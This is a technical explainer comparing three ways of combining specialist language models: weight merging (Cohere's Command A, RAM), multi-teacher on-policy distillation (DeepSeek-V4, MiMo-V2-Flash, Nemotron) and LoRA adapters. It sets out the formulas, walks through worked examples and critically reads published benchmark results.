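It is surprising that averaging works, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, and a point halfway between two good sets of weights could easily be useless. The usual explanation treats the loss as a landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Pretraining takes the model down into a wide basin, and fine-tuning moves it only a short way. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) supports this explanation. It found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended up close together in one basin, unlike models trained from random starting weights.

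If the basin is shaped like a bowl, the loss on any task $t$ at the midpoint can't be higher than the average of the two specialists' losses:

$$L_t\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_b\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}L_t(\theta_a) + \tfrac{1}{2}L_t(\theta_b)$$

This rules out a collapse, but the guarantee is much weaker than a developer wants, because the merged model could still be as bad at mathematics as the average of the mathematics specialist and the writing specialist.

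Two more findings help explain why merges often do better than that. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suspect this is why adding them together does so little damage. The two-weight example exaggerates the conflict because its vectors point partly away from each other. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), adding two task vectors has roughly the same effect inside the network as adding the features each would produce alone.

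Suppose each specialist takes one step of gradient descent from the starting model, with step size $\eta$. Its task vector is then $-\eta \nabla L_d(\theta_0)$, and the sum of the task vectors is exactly the step that a single model would take if it trained on all the domains together. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) develops this link between task vectors and gradients and uses it to explain both the successes and the limits of task arithmetic. The match becomes less exact the longer the specialists train, because each one calculates its later steps from its own weights, which don't include the others' updates.

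The valley picture also indicates that merging will fail in some cases, most clearly when the models don't share a starting point. Two networks that learned the same skill separately may store it in different neurons, so averaging their weights can mix unrelated parts. Models with different architectures can't be averaged at all, since their weights don't correspond.

A shared starting point is not always enough for averaging to work. Large training steps can carry a specialist out of the valley, which is one reason Wortsman and colleagues test each model before adding it to a greedy soup. Ilharco and colleagues found that higher learning rates hurt merged models more than they hurt the specialists. Averaging may also be less reliable for language tasks than for image tasks. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained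 model settled into a few separate valleys.

Long additional training is risky too. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changed each weight by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining could quickly bring the changes to around 0.03, at which point DARE no longer worked. A specialist trained on a large body of new text may therefore be a poor candidate for merging, even if it performs its own task very well.

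### Cohere's Command A

Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, used merging twice in training a model with 111 billion weights. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the process:

1. Cohere fine-tuned the base model into a general instruction-following model.
2. From that model it fine-tuned six specialists, which it calls experts: code, mathematics, safety, multilingual work, long documents, and *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means answering from documents that the software looks up.
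3. It merged the six into one model.
4. It trained six new experts from the merged model, this time with preference pairs or verifiable rewards, depending on the domain.
5. It merged those six as well.
6. It trained the result further to improve its style and its appeal to human readers, a stage that Cohere calls polishing.

Cohere used a weighted average for both merges, $\theta = \sum_d w_d \theta_d$, where the $w_d$ add up to 1. In the two-weight example, giving mathematics 0.7 and writing 0.3 would produce $(1.22, 1.08)$. The team searched for good values of $w_d$ largely by hand, raising an expert's share when the merged model did badly in its domain. It also tried task vectors and another, more complicated method, but found no significant improvement.

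The merged model scored 1.8% lower than the experts on average. RAG and general performance dropped least, and code dropped most. The 1.8% is a fraction of the experts' full scores, which include what their capable starting model could already do, so merging may have lost a much larger share of what the experts had gained. The small drop therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the $1/N$ argument, by which six experts with equal shares would each keep only a sixth of their task vector. For example, if the starting model had scored 70 on some test and the expert 75, a merged model that scored 1.8% less than the expert would get 73.65 and keep 73% of the gain. Cohere doesn't publish the starting scores needed to work out the real figure.

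The experts were also unusually compatible. Cohere trained each expert on a little data from other domains to keep the experts from diverging, and it found that even small differences in style or formatting between them could damage a merge. The model's size, 111 billion weights, may also have helped. Large changes to an expert's share of the merge usually altered performance in its domain by only 2% or 3%, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything.

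Merging did not finish the job. Cohere found that a small amount of fine-tuning afterwards, with steps 10 to 20 times smaller than in the main fine-tuning, brought many scores up to the experts' level or above it. Polishing then made a large difference to human readers. Cohere asked people to compare answers from its model with answers from GPT-4o, counting a tie as half a win:

| Type of prompt | Win rate after merging | Win rate after polishing |
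|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The finished model still lacked some of the code expert's skill. It scored 79.5% on Spider, a test of database queries, against the expert's 85.5%, and 55.7% against 64.6% on translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. But it did better than the expert at fixing real software bugs, scoring 26.8% against 23.4%. Because these scores were measured after polishing, they can't show how much of the losses or the gain is due to merging.

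### Merging specialists trained by reinforcement learning

Most merging methods date from when specialists were trained by supervised fine-tuning. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* that reinforcement learning changes the weights in a different pattern, which the older methods handle badly.

Yuan and colleagues studied three specialists that other teams had trained with RL from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one for coding, one for using tools and one for working with long documents, which they call memory. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. The coding specialist had changed 3.2% of its weights, the tool specialist 46.2% and the memory specialist 54.3%. This variation is more striking than the sparsity the researchers describe. They call such task vectors sparse, meaning that most entries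 are zero, which is plainly true of the coding specialist but hardly fits the memory specialist, which changed more than half of its weights.

The weights that the specialists changed also overlapped to very different degrees. Only 6.3% of the weights changed by the coding specialist were unique to it, compared with 40.8% for the tool specialist and 47.5% for the memory specialist. Yuan and colleagues added only these unique changes to the starting model, one specialist at a time. Performance improved a great deal in that specialist's own domain and barely fell in the others. When they divided the changes by three before adding them, as a plain average of three models would, much of the improvement disappeared, an effect they call *signal dilution*. Averaging a change with two zeros weakens it without resolving any conflict, because the other two specialists left that weight unchanged.

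Their remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats unique and shared changes differently. If $T_p$ is the set of specialists that changed weight $p$, the merged change is

$$\tau^p = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if no specialist changed it} \\ \lambda_d \, \tau_d^{\,p} & \text{if only specialist } d \text{ changed it} \\ \dfrac{1}{|T_p|}\displaystyle\sum_{d \in T_p} \tau_d^{\,p} & \text{if several did} \end{cases}$$

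In plain RAM, $\lambda_d$ is 1. A variant called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes a little to make up for what the specialist loses when the method averages its shared changes. It sets $\lambda_d = 1 + 0.1\rho_d$, where $\rho_d$ is the number of shared changes divided by the number of unique changes, capped at 2.

RAM would give the same result as a plain average in the two-weight example, because both specialists changed both weights. If a third weight also started at 1, and the mathematics specialist raised it to 1.3 while the writing specialist left it alone, a plain average would give 1.15 and RAM would keep 1.3. The mathematics specialist would then have two shared changes and one unique one, so $\rho$ would be 2, $\lambda$ would be 1.2, and RAM+ would give 1.36.

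Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on 12 measures, four in each domain. The table shows each method's average score in each domain. The last column gives the retained gain, with each specialist's score in its own domain set to 100%.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All 12 | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 | 0% |
| Each specialist in its own domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.43 | 100% |
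| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 | 61% |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 | 72% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 | 93% |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 | 102% |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 | 113% |

The results for task arithmetic fit the dilution argument fairly well. Coding, where almost all the specialist's changes were shared, lost nothing, while tool use kept only about a third of its gain. The results for TIES fit less well. Yuan and colleagues say that existing methods in effect divide unique changes by the number of models, but TIES averages only the specialists that still have a change with the elected sign after trimming. A unique change that survives trimming therefore keeps its full size. Trimming is a more likely explanation, because keeping only the top 20% of weights, as Yadav and colleagues suggest, would discard more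 than half of what the tool specialist learned.

RAM+ beating the specialists is the most impressive result in the table, but there are reasons for caution. The memory specialist was already better than the coding specialist on one of the two coding benchmarks, so beating the coding specialist there is less impressive. One of the largest gains over a specialist, from 58.33 to 70.83 on a tool-use test, looks like 17 right answers instead of 14, because every score on that test is a multiple of one twenty-fourth. Yuan and colleagues also tried five rescaling strengths on these same measures, and the one they chose for RAM+ scored best. The other three strengths above zero averaged between 65.35 and 65.83, still ahead of plain RAM and every older method.

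The advantage over older methods also held when Yuan and colleagues merged the specialists in pairs, and when they merged search, mathematics and tool specialists built on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. They didn't test models with more than 7 billion weights, and they expect more collisions as the number of specialists grows. Cohere merged its second set of experts for Command A with a plain weighted average, which suggests that larger models may need less of this care. However, most of those experts' changes may not have come from the kind of RL that Yuan and colleagues studied, because Cohere relied heavily on preference training with fixed sets of answers at that stage.

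### What merging saves a developer

Once the specialists exist, merging them takes very little computation, because it only involves adding and multiplying their stored weights to produce a new model. Yu and colleagues did all their merging on ordinary processors, without the graphics chips that training requires. The specialists still cost money to train, so the saving is largest for a developer who already has them or can download them.

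Merging also needs none of the data used to train the specialists. A hospital could share a medical model's weights without sharing its patients' records, although weights can sometimes leak training data. Developers can also use models that strangers have published. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and tried adding each one's task vector to their own fine-tuned models. Adding the best vector for each of four language tasks raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain that required no new training. The researchers needed held-out examples to choose the vector and its scale, so a developer with no data would have to rely on default settings.

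For a company, the biggest advantage of merging may be that teams can work independently. Joint training requires every team to agree on one mixture of data and one schedule. At Cohere, each team chose its own data, settings and training method, and the teams worked in parallel. This suited domains as different as code, where automatic checks make it easy to generate large amounts of training data, and safety, where Cohere relied more on human annotators. If one team improves its expert, the company can merge again without retraining the other five. If a new code expert makes the model's prose worse, the company can reduce that expert's share in the merge or go back to the old one, which a developer with a single jointly trained model can't do.

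The teams are less independent than this sounds, because a better specialist doesn't always make a better merge. Cohere found that including its strongest reasoning models sometimes hurt the merged model's other abilities. It had to build test merges that each left out one expert to find which one was harming the others, then change how that expert was trained. It concluded that consistency between the experts mattered more than how good each one was.

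Testing takes up much of the time that merging saves. Every new set of shares produces another model to evaluate, and Cohere tracked about 500 measures. Cohere could make a candidate merge quickly and with little computation, but the tests took so much computing time that evaluation became the main bottleneck.

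## The case for distilling specialists into one model

Merging combines the specialists' weights, so opposing changes to the same weight can cancel. Distillation instead combines their behaviour, by training another model, the *student*, to give each possible next token the probability that the right specialist, or *teacher*, would give it. Many laboratories adopted *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD) in 2026. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has written itself.

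### How the student learns

Ma and colleagues, a team from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and Peking University, set out the procedure as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on examples from every domain.
2. The developer makes a copy of that model for each domain, trains it into a specialist with RL, and freezes its weights.
3. The student starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model. The training software draws a prompt, and the student writes an answer.
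4. The software runs the specialist for that prompt's domain over the student's answer, which gives the specialist's probabilities at every position.
5. The software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's, then draws new prompts.

During this last stage, the specialist only processes finished answers, which takes far less time than generating them. Ma and colleagues found that this added almost nothing to the length of the run.

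The student minimises the *reverse KL divergence* from the specialist, averaged over the tokens of its own answers. At a single position in an answer, the divergence is

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\big(\ln \pi_\theta(v) - \ln \pi_d(v)\big)$$

Here $\pi_d$ is the specialist for the prompt's domain, $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. The sum is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability and positive otherwise.

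Suppose the student is explaining the medical test from earlier and has written "the chance of illness is about". Only two tokens are possible, "2" and "95". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the mathematics specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Many developers don't compute the whole sum. They look only at the token $y_t$ that the student actually wrote, and use the difference

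$$A_t = \log \pi_d(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

in place of the advantage in an ordinary RL algorithm. If the student wrote "2", the signal is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59$, and that token becomes more likely. If it wrote "95", the signal is $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$, and that token becomes less likely. Once the student has reached (0.8, 0.2), the signals shrink to +0.12 and −0.69, and at (0.9, 0.1) they vanish. RL with a checker would keep pushing the student towards "2" for as long as it sometimes wrote "95".

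Distillation also gives more detailed feedback than a reward. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, so one wrong line in a long proof can penalize the correct lines too. MOPD scores each token separately, and most of the correction applies to tokens where the specialist's predictions differ from the student's.

### Why not simply copy the specialists' answers?

An older method fine-tunes the student only on answers that the specialists wrote. A mathematics specialist will seldom write "95" in this example, so its answers seldom show how to recover from that mistake, and a student that makes it has had little training in how to continue. Researchers call this problem *exposure bias*. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a classic result on imitation that if a learner sees only an expert's own path, the total error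 from its small mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, so in the worst case doubling the length of an answer quadruples the error. The error can grow more slowly if the expert advises the learner on the learner's own attempts, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A specialist may be unable to do so if it has never encountered that kind of mistake either.

The two methods also measure disagreement differently. Fine-tuning on a specialist's answers minimises the *forward* KL divergence, which weights each token by the specialist's probability instead of the student's. In the two-token example, the forward KL is 0.37 nats. Forward KL penalises a student most for neglecting something the specialist would write, while reverse KL penalises it most for writing something the specialist wouldn't. If a specialist opens half its stories in one style and half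 in another, and the student can't master both, forward KL pushes the student to cover both, perhaps with a muddle of the two, while reverse KL lets it settle on one. Settling on one seems a good trade-off for proofs, since one valid route is enough, but riskier for fiction, where variety matters.

### DeepSeek-V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its V4 models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3.2, the predecessor to V4, went through a stage of joint RL. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps most of the older recipe but replaces the joint RL stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists.

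DeepSeek trained a specialist for each target domain, such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and *agent* work (tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps). Each one went through supervised fine-tuning on its domain and then GRPO. The company also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, by changing the penalty on long answers and the space allowed for reasoning. The student then minimised a weighted sum of its divergences from the specialists,

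$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

with larger weights $w_i$ for the specialists that DeepSeek considered more important. Mathematics prompts still went with the mathematics specialist and programming prompts with the coding specialist.

For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model, which outputs only a score, with a *generative reward model*, which uses a rubric to reason about an answer in words before scoring it. The model being trained judged its own answers, and RL improved both its answers and its judgements. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this made the scoring robust and required only a small set of human annotations. However, the paper gives no figures for the judge's accuracy, and a model that judges its own answers may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

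DeepSeek also compared the student with each specialist over the full vocabulary instead of only the token the student wrote. In the two-token example, the single-token signal averages −0.51, but each draw is either +0.59 or −1.61, with equal probability, so it always misses the average by 1.1. DeepSeek says that this noise often makes training unstable. Summing over the full vocabulary removes the noise, but with more than 100,000 tokens, storing every specialist's probabilities at every position would take too much space even on disk. DeepSeek instead stored the output of each specialist's last layer, which is far smaller, and recomputed the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorted the training examples by specialist, so that the software had to load the weights that turn each specialist's output into probabilities only once per small batch.

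Other developers disagree about whether scoring the full vocabulary is worth the trouble. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes doing so, to distill twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion weights. *Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling seven specialists by scoring only the sampled token, although the developers' software could score the full vocabulary. Ma and colleagues tried a compromise, scoring each specialist's 64 likeliest tokens, and it did slightly worse than the single-token signal. They suspect that noise matters little when the student and the specialists are already similar.

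*DeepSeek-V4* claims that distillation in practice avoids the losses that often come with merging and joint RL, but it doesn't test this. It gives no scores for the specialists, so readers can't work out how much of their gain the student retained, and it doesn't compare the student with a merged or jointly trained version. The finished model is strong in very different domains. With a large amount of computation, it scored 120 out of 120 on formal proofs of the 2025 Putnam competition problems, and evaluators preferred the quality of its prose in Chinese creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5% of the time. But DeepSeek also changed the architecture and the pretraining, and either could account for much of the improvement.

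### Xiaomi's controlled test

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of combining mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, on a broad set of examples, then trained specialists in the three domains from the fine-tuned model. Their normalised score is the retained gain averaged over the domains, with 0 for the starting model and 1 for the specialists. The domain figures below follow from their benchmark results.

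| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint RL | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Cascade RL | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

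Plain averaging kept about a third of the gain, as one would naively expect from a method that keeps a third of each of three task vectors. Copying the specialists' answers worked well for instruction following but lost a third of the gain in software engineering, where a single task can take up to 50 rounds of interaction. This fits the exposure-bias argument, because a long task gives the student many more chances to depart from what the specialist would do.

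MOPD's lead over joint RL is less secure than its lead over averaging. MOPD and joint RL scored almost the same in mathematics, and more than half of the difference between their normalised scores comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of the problems and the jointly trained one 48.8%. That is a difference of eight problems on a test of 500, each attempted once. The distilled model's consistency across domains is more convincing. It kept at least 91% of the gain in all three, and only joint RL came close to that. However, all three domains have some form of automatic check, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on fiction or conversation.

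The model also learned faster through distillation. It matched the specialists after roughly 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to get close. But training each specialist had already taken about as many answers as joint RL needed per domain, so the whole procedure used more answers than joint RL.

### MiMo-V2-Flash

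Xiaomi had already used the method on a much larger model, with 309 billion weights, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced the name MOPD. The instruction-following row below comes from Ma and colleagues, and the other rows come from the technical report.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2025) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
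| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Difficult chat prompts (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The distilled model scored slightly above the specialists in mathematics and programming, but kept only about a third of the web research specialist's gain. In the two Arena-Hard rows, chat and creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, so the aim was presumably to hold steady. Chat improved anyway, but creative writing lost 3.9 points. Ma and colleagues' later table leaves out both web research and creative writing, which makes the method look more uniformly successful than it was. A developer who wants the same model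 to write fiction should test its writing after distillation, though one drop on one benchmark doesn't prove that distillation harms prose.

### Why the specialists should share the student's origin

Distilling from a stronger specialist can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model from the same family that is better at mathematics. The student's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 54.48 before distillation. It rose to 65.31 with the original specialist but fell to 51.56 with the larger one. When they used the 64 most likely tokens instead of the sampled one, training collapsed after about 18 steps and the score ended at 0.42.

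At the start of training, the student's divergence from the larger model was about 0.19 nats per token, nearly five times its divergence from the original specialist. The larger model therefore assigned low probability to much of the student's output, and most of the signals were negative. A negative signal makes a token less likely without identifying a better one. In the two-token example there is only one alternative, but with a real vocabulary the student can end up using only the few phrases that are penalized least.

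NVIDIA ran into a milder form of the problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, because different teams had developed the student and many of the specialists in parallel, with different fine-tuning data. Just before distillation, NVIDIA gave the student a *warm-up*, a very light round of supervised fine-tuning on examples from the specialists' training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the student's score on a test of office work rose from 28.9 to 35.3 without the warm-up and to 46.7 with it, while the specialist scored 49.5. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) proposes detecting a bad match between student and specialist in advance by taking text the student has written and counting how many of the student's most likely next tokens are also among the specialist's.

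According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, a 2026 community article on the Hugging Face website, the teachers in these recipes are usually the same size as the student. Distillation is better known as a way to make a small model imitate a large one, but here the specialists are useful because of their extra training in one domain.

### What other laboratories do with it

NVIDIA turned to distillation because, as the number of kinds of task in joint RL grew, each got only a few prompts per batch and the balance between them became harder to set. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes joint RL followed by distillation from more than ten specialists, including ones for chat, search, factual accuracy and resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. The distilled model retained 88% of the specialists' gain on fixing software bugs, 80% on not inventing facts and 117% on a test of long conversations,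 but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

According to NVIDIA, distillation works when the specialist assigns higher probability to some outputs the student can already produce, such as checking a file before editing it or saying it doesn't know. The reasoning specialist had gained much of its advantage from a large set of DeepSeek V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. If the student never generates the key step of such a solution, the specialist cannot reinforce it. MiMo-V2-Flash's low web research score may have a similar cause, since its web research teacher was the only specialist in that table trained by supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

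*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* divides 90% of the distillation among four specialists and uses the other 10% for a "self-anchor", which presumably keeps the student close to its earlier behavior on tasks the specialists don't cover.

The Chinese company Z.ai trains its GLM-5 model with RL, first for reasoning and then for general use. *GLM-5* (2026) says that skills can erode along the way, so a final stage uses distillation to restore them. The teachers are checkpoints saved at the end of the earlier stages, and the prompts come from those checkpoints' own training. Z.ai already had the checkpoints, so it didn't need to train any specialists for this.

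Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3* (2026) lists RL across domains among the highlights of the model's training. A set of research notes on the release, also headed *Kimi K3*, describes nine RL specialists, divided by domain and reasoning effort, which the company distilled into one model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two specialists, one for reasoning and agent work and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

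### Can a student outdo its specialists?

The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches its specialists exactly, so distillation appears to limit the combined model to the specialists' performance. RL doesn't impose this limit, because a better answer gets a higher reward even if no specialist could have produced it.

Students sometimes outperform their teachers, as MiMo-V2-Flash did in mathematics. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 54.0 on a test of command-line work, compared with 50.0 for its specialist. Its lead was especially clear on data science tasks, where NVIDIA suspects that training from the office-work specialist helped. Developers can't count on this kind of transfer, however. In Ma and colleagues' controlled test, the student fell slightly short of its specialists in every domain.

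A developer can raise the ceiling by adding a reward. The formula in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_d(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{reward}}$$

where $A_{\text{reward}}$ is an ordinary RL advantage and $\alpha$ sets its influence. An answer that passes its tests then earns credit even where the specialist would have written something else. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* rejects this deliberately, on the grounds that matching twelve strong specialists is enough of a goal for this stage.

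The other way is to repeat the procedure. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from their distilled student. The new specialists reached a normalised score of 1.030, better than the originals, and distilling them raised the student's score from 0.937 to 0.986. NVIDIA also used two rounds. The ceiling therefore rises with each round, but each round needs another set of specialists.

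### Prompts that belong to no single domain

Standard MOPD needs a domain label on every prompt to determine which specialist scores the answer. The earlier request for both a program and a note to a frightened friend has no single right label. If it is labeled as coding, the coding specialist will score the note as well as the program.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) drops the labels and lets every specialist score every token, with weights that change from token to token. One might give the most weight to the most confident specialist, but this worked badly, because the mathematics specialist was more confident than the others almost regardless of the text. The method that worked best, ExpertAlign, looks at what each specialist learned. For the student's 16 likeliest next tokens it computes two lists of numbers,

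$$e_i = \log p_i - \log p_{\text{base}}, \qquad d_i = \log p_i - \log p_{\text{student}}$$

where $p_i$ is specialist $i$'s probability for each token and $p_{\text{base}}$ is that of the model from which all the specialists started. The list $e_i$ is what training changed in the specialist, and $d_i$ is how the specialist would change the student. Each specialist's weight is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two lists, or zero if the cosine is negative.

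In the two-token example, suppose the base model gives (0.5, 0.5), so that $e = (+0.59, -1.61)$. If the student also gives (0.5, 0.5), then $d$ is identical to $e$, the cosine is 1, and the specialist gets full weight. But if the student has reached (0.95, 0.05), then $d = (-0.05, +0.69)$. Matching the specialist would now pull the student back towards the base model, so the cosine is negative and ExpertAlign gives the specialist no weight. This may be partly why students trained this way can outperform their teachers.

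The experiments used three specialists, in mathematics, code and instruction following, to train a student of the same size, 4 billion weights. On labelled prompts, ExpertAlign averaged 54.58 over nine tests without using the labels. Standard MOPD, which used them, averaged 50.63, and averaging the specialists' signals gave 48.16. The specialists, each tested in its own domain, averaged 52.13. On a mixture of chat and mathematics prompts without labels, ExpertAlign scored 53.76, against 48.76 for standard MOPD using labels guessed by another language model. Repeated runs with different random seeds support the advantage over standard MOPD. Restricting ExpertAlign to the specialist for the prompt's own domain lowered its average by 2.75 points, so the other specialists also helped. The extra scoring increased training computation by about 18% per token.

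These are small models, and none of the nine tests measures the quality of conversation or prose. Song and Zheng describe an approach called VG-OPD that might suit such work better. It uses rubrics, and draws on a specialist only if that specialist's own answer did better on a criterion the student failed. In the case of the worried friend, a specialist whose answer acknowledged the fear could correct a student whose answer didn't, whatever the specialist's official domain. A related method, MT-SDPO, draws only on specialists whose answers have passed a check, but this precaution brought no overall improvement for one of the students tested.

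Reliable labels don't guarantee a fair balance between tasks either. In one mixture that Song and Zheng cite from *Open-MOPD*, instruction following made up about a fifth of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens that the specialists scored, because its answers were much shorter than those in mathematics and code. A developer who wants good short replies may have to give them extra weight.

### The cost of training specialists first

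Distillation can't begin until the specialists have been trained. Song and Zheng mention a comparison in which distillation added between 14% and 19% to the compute used to train the specialists by RL.

For a large company the extra cost may be acceptable, because separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, as Cohere's did before merging. If a software engineering run goes wrong, the company restarts only that run, whereas a failure in joint RL can mean restarting training for every domain. To add a domain later, the company trains one new specialist and distills again.

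Merging has the same advantages and skips the final round of training, so the case for distillation depends on how much more of the specialists' gains it preserves. The evidence on this conflicts. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that, for text specialists with a common base, merging recovered most of the gains, and well-tuned fine-tuning on the specialists' answers did as well as MOPD. It also cites work on video specialists in which MOPD beat averaging. A developer can combine the two methods by merging the specialists first and then distilling them into the merged model. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merging specialists that handle images as well as text closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists before any distillation, leaving about a third for the student to learn.

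## The case for a separate adapter for each task

Merging and distillation both produce one set of weights that has to hold every specialist's skills. A developer can instead leave the base model unchanged and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, for each task. The same base model then uses a mathematics adapter when a user requests a proof and a writing adapter when a user requests a story.

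### How LoRA works

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which dates from 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full training can change every entry of such a matrix, $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $r$ is the *rank* and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, often 32. If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 16, then $A$ reduces 4,096 input numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 to 4,096. $W$ has 16,777,216 weights. $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 each, so the adapter has 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as $W$.

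The saving comes with a restriction, which is easiest to see in a two-by-two matrix. With rank 1 and a scale of 1, an adapter might be

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is −0.5 times the first. The rows of every rank-1 adapter are multiples of one another, so it can't raise only the top-left and bottom-right entries, which full training could do. A higher rank loosens this restriction.

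$B$ starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect at first. Training then changes only $A$ and $B$. The trained adapter is a compressed task vector, since it changes each matrix by $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$.

Adapters also take less memory and computation to train. Full training has to store extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, often at high precision. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from September 2025, full training usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. For an $N \times N$ weight matrix $W$, full training takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to work out how to change $W$. LoRA skips the last of these and adds $6Nr$ for the two thin matrices. With $N = 4{,}096$ and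 $r = 16$, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications, 67% of the 50.3 million that full training takes.

### Whether adapters match full training

For a while the evidence seemed to be against adapters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full training on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompts with answers or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. With LoRA, the model learned less of the new domain but kept more of what it could already do.

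Later experiments suggest that LoRA learns less than full training only under certain conditions. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, so a developer who reuses the full-training rate will probably conclude that LoRA is worse than it is. In supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full training and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept pace up to a point and then slowed, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

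In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter was enough. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this, because RL with one score per answer supplies very little information. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each score conveys one bit, that is about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model used in that run has about 3 million weights in which to store them. The argument doesn't extend to multi-teacher distillation, where the student gets a signal at every token, so a distilled student might need a much larger adapter.

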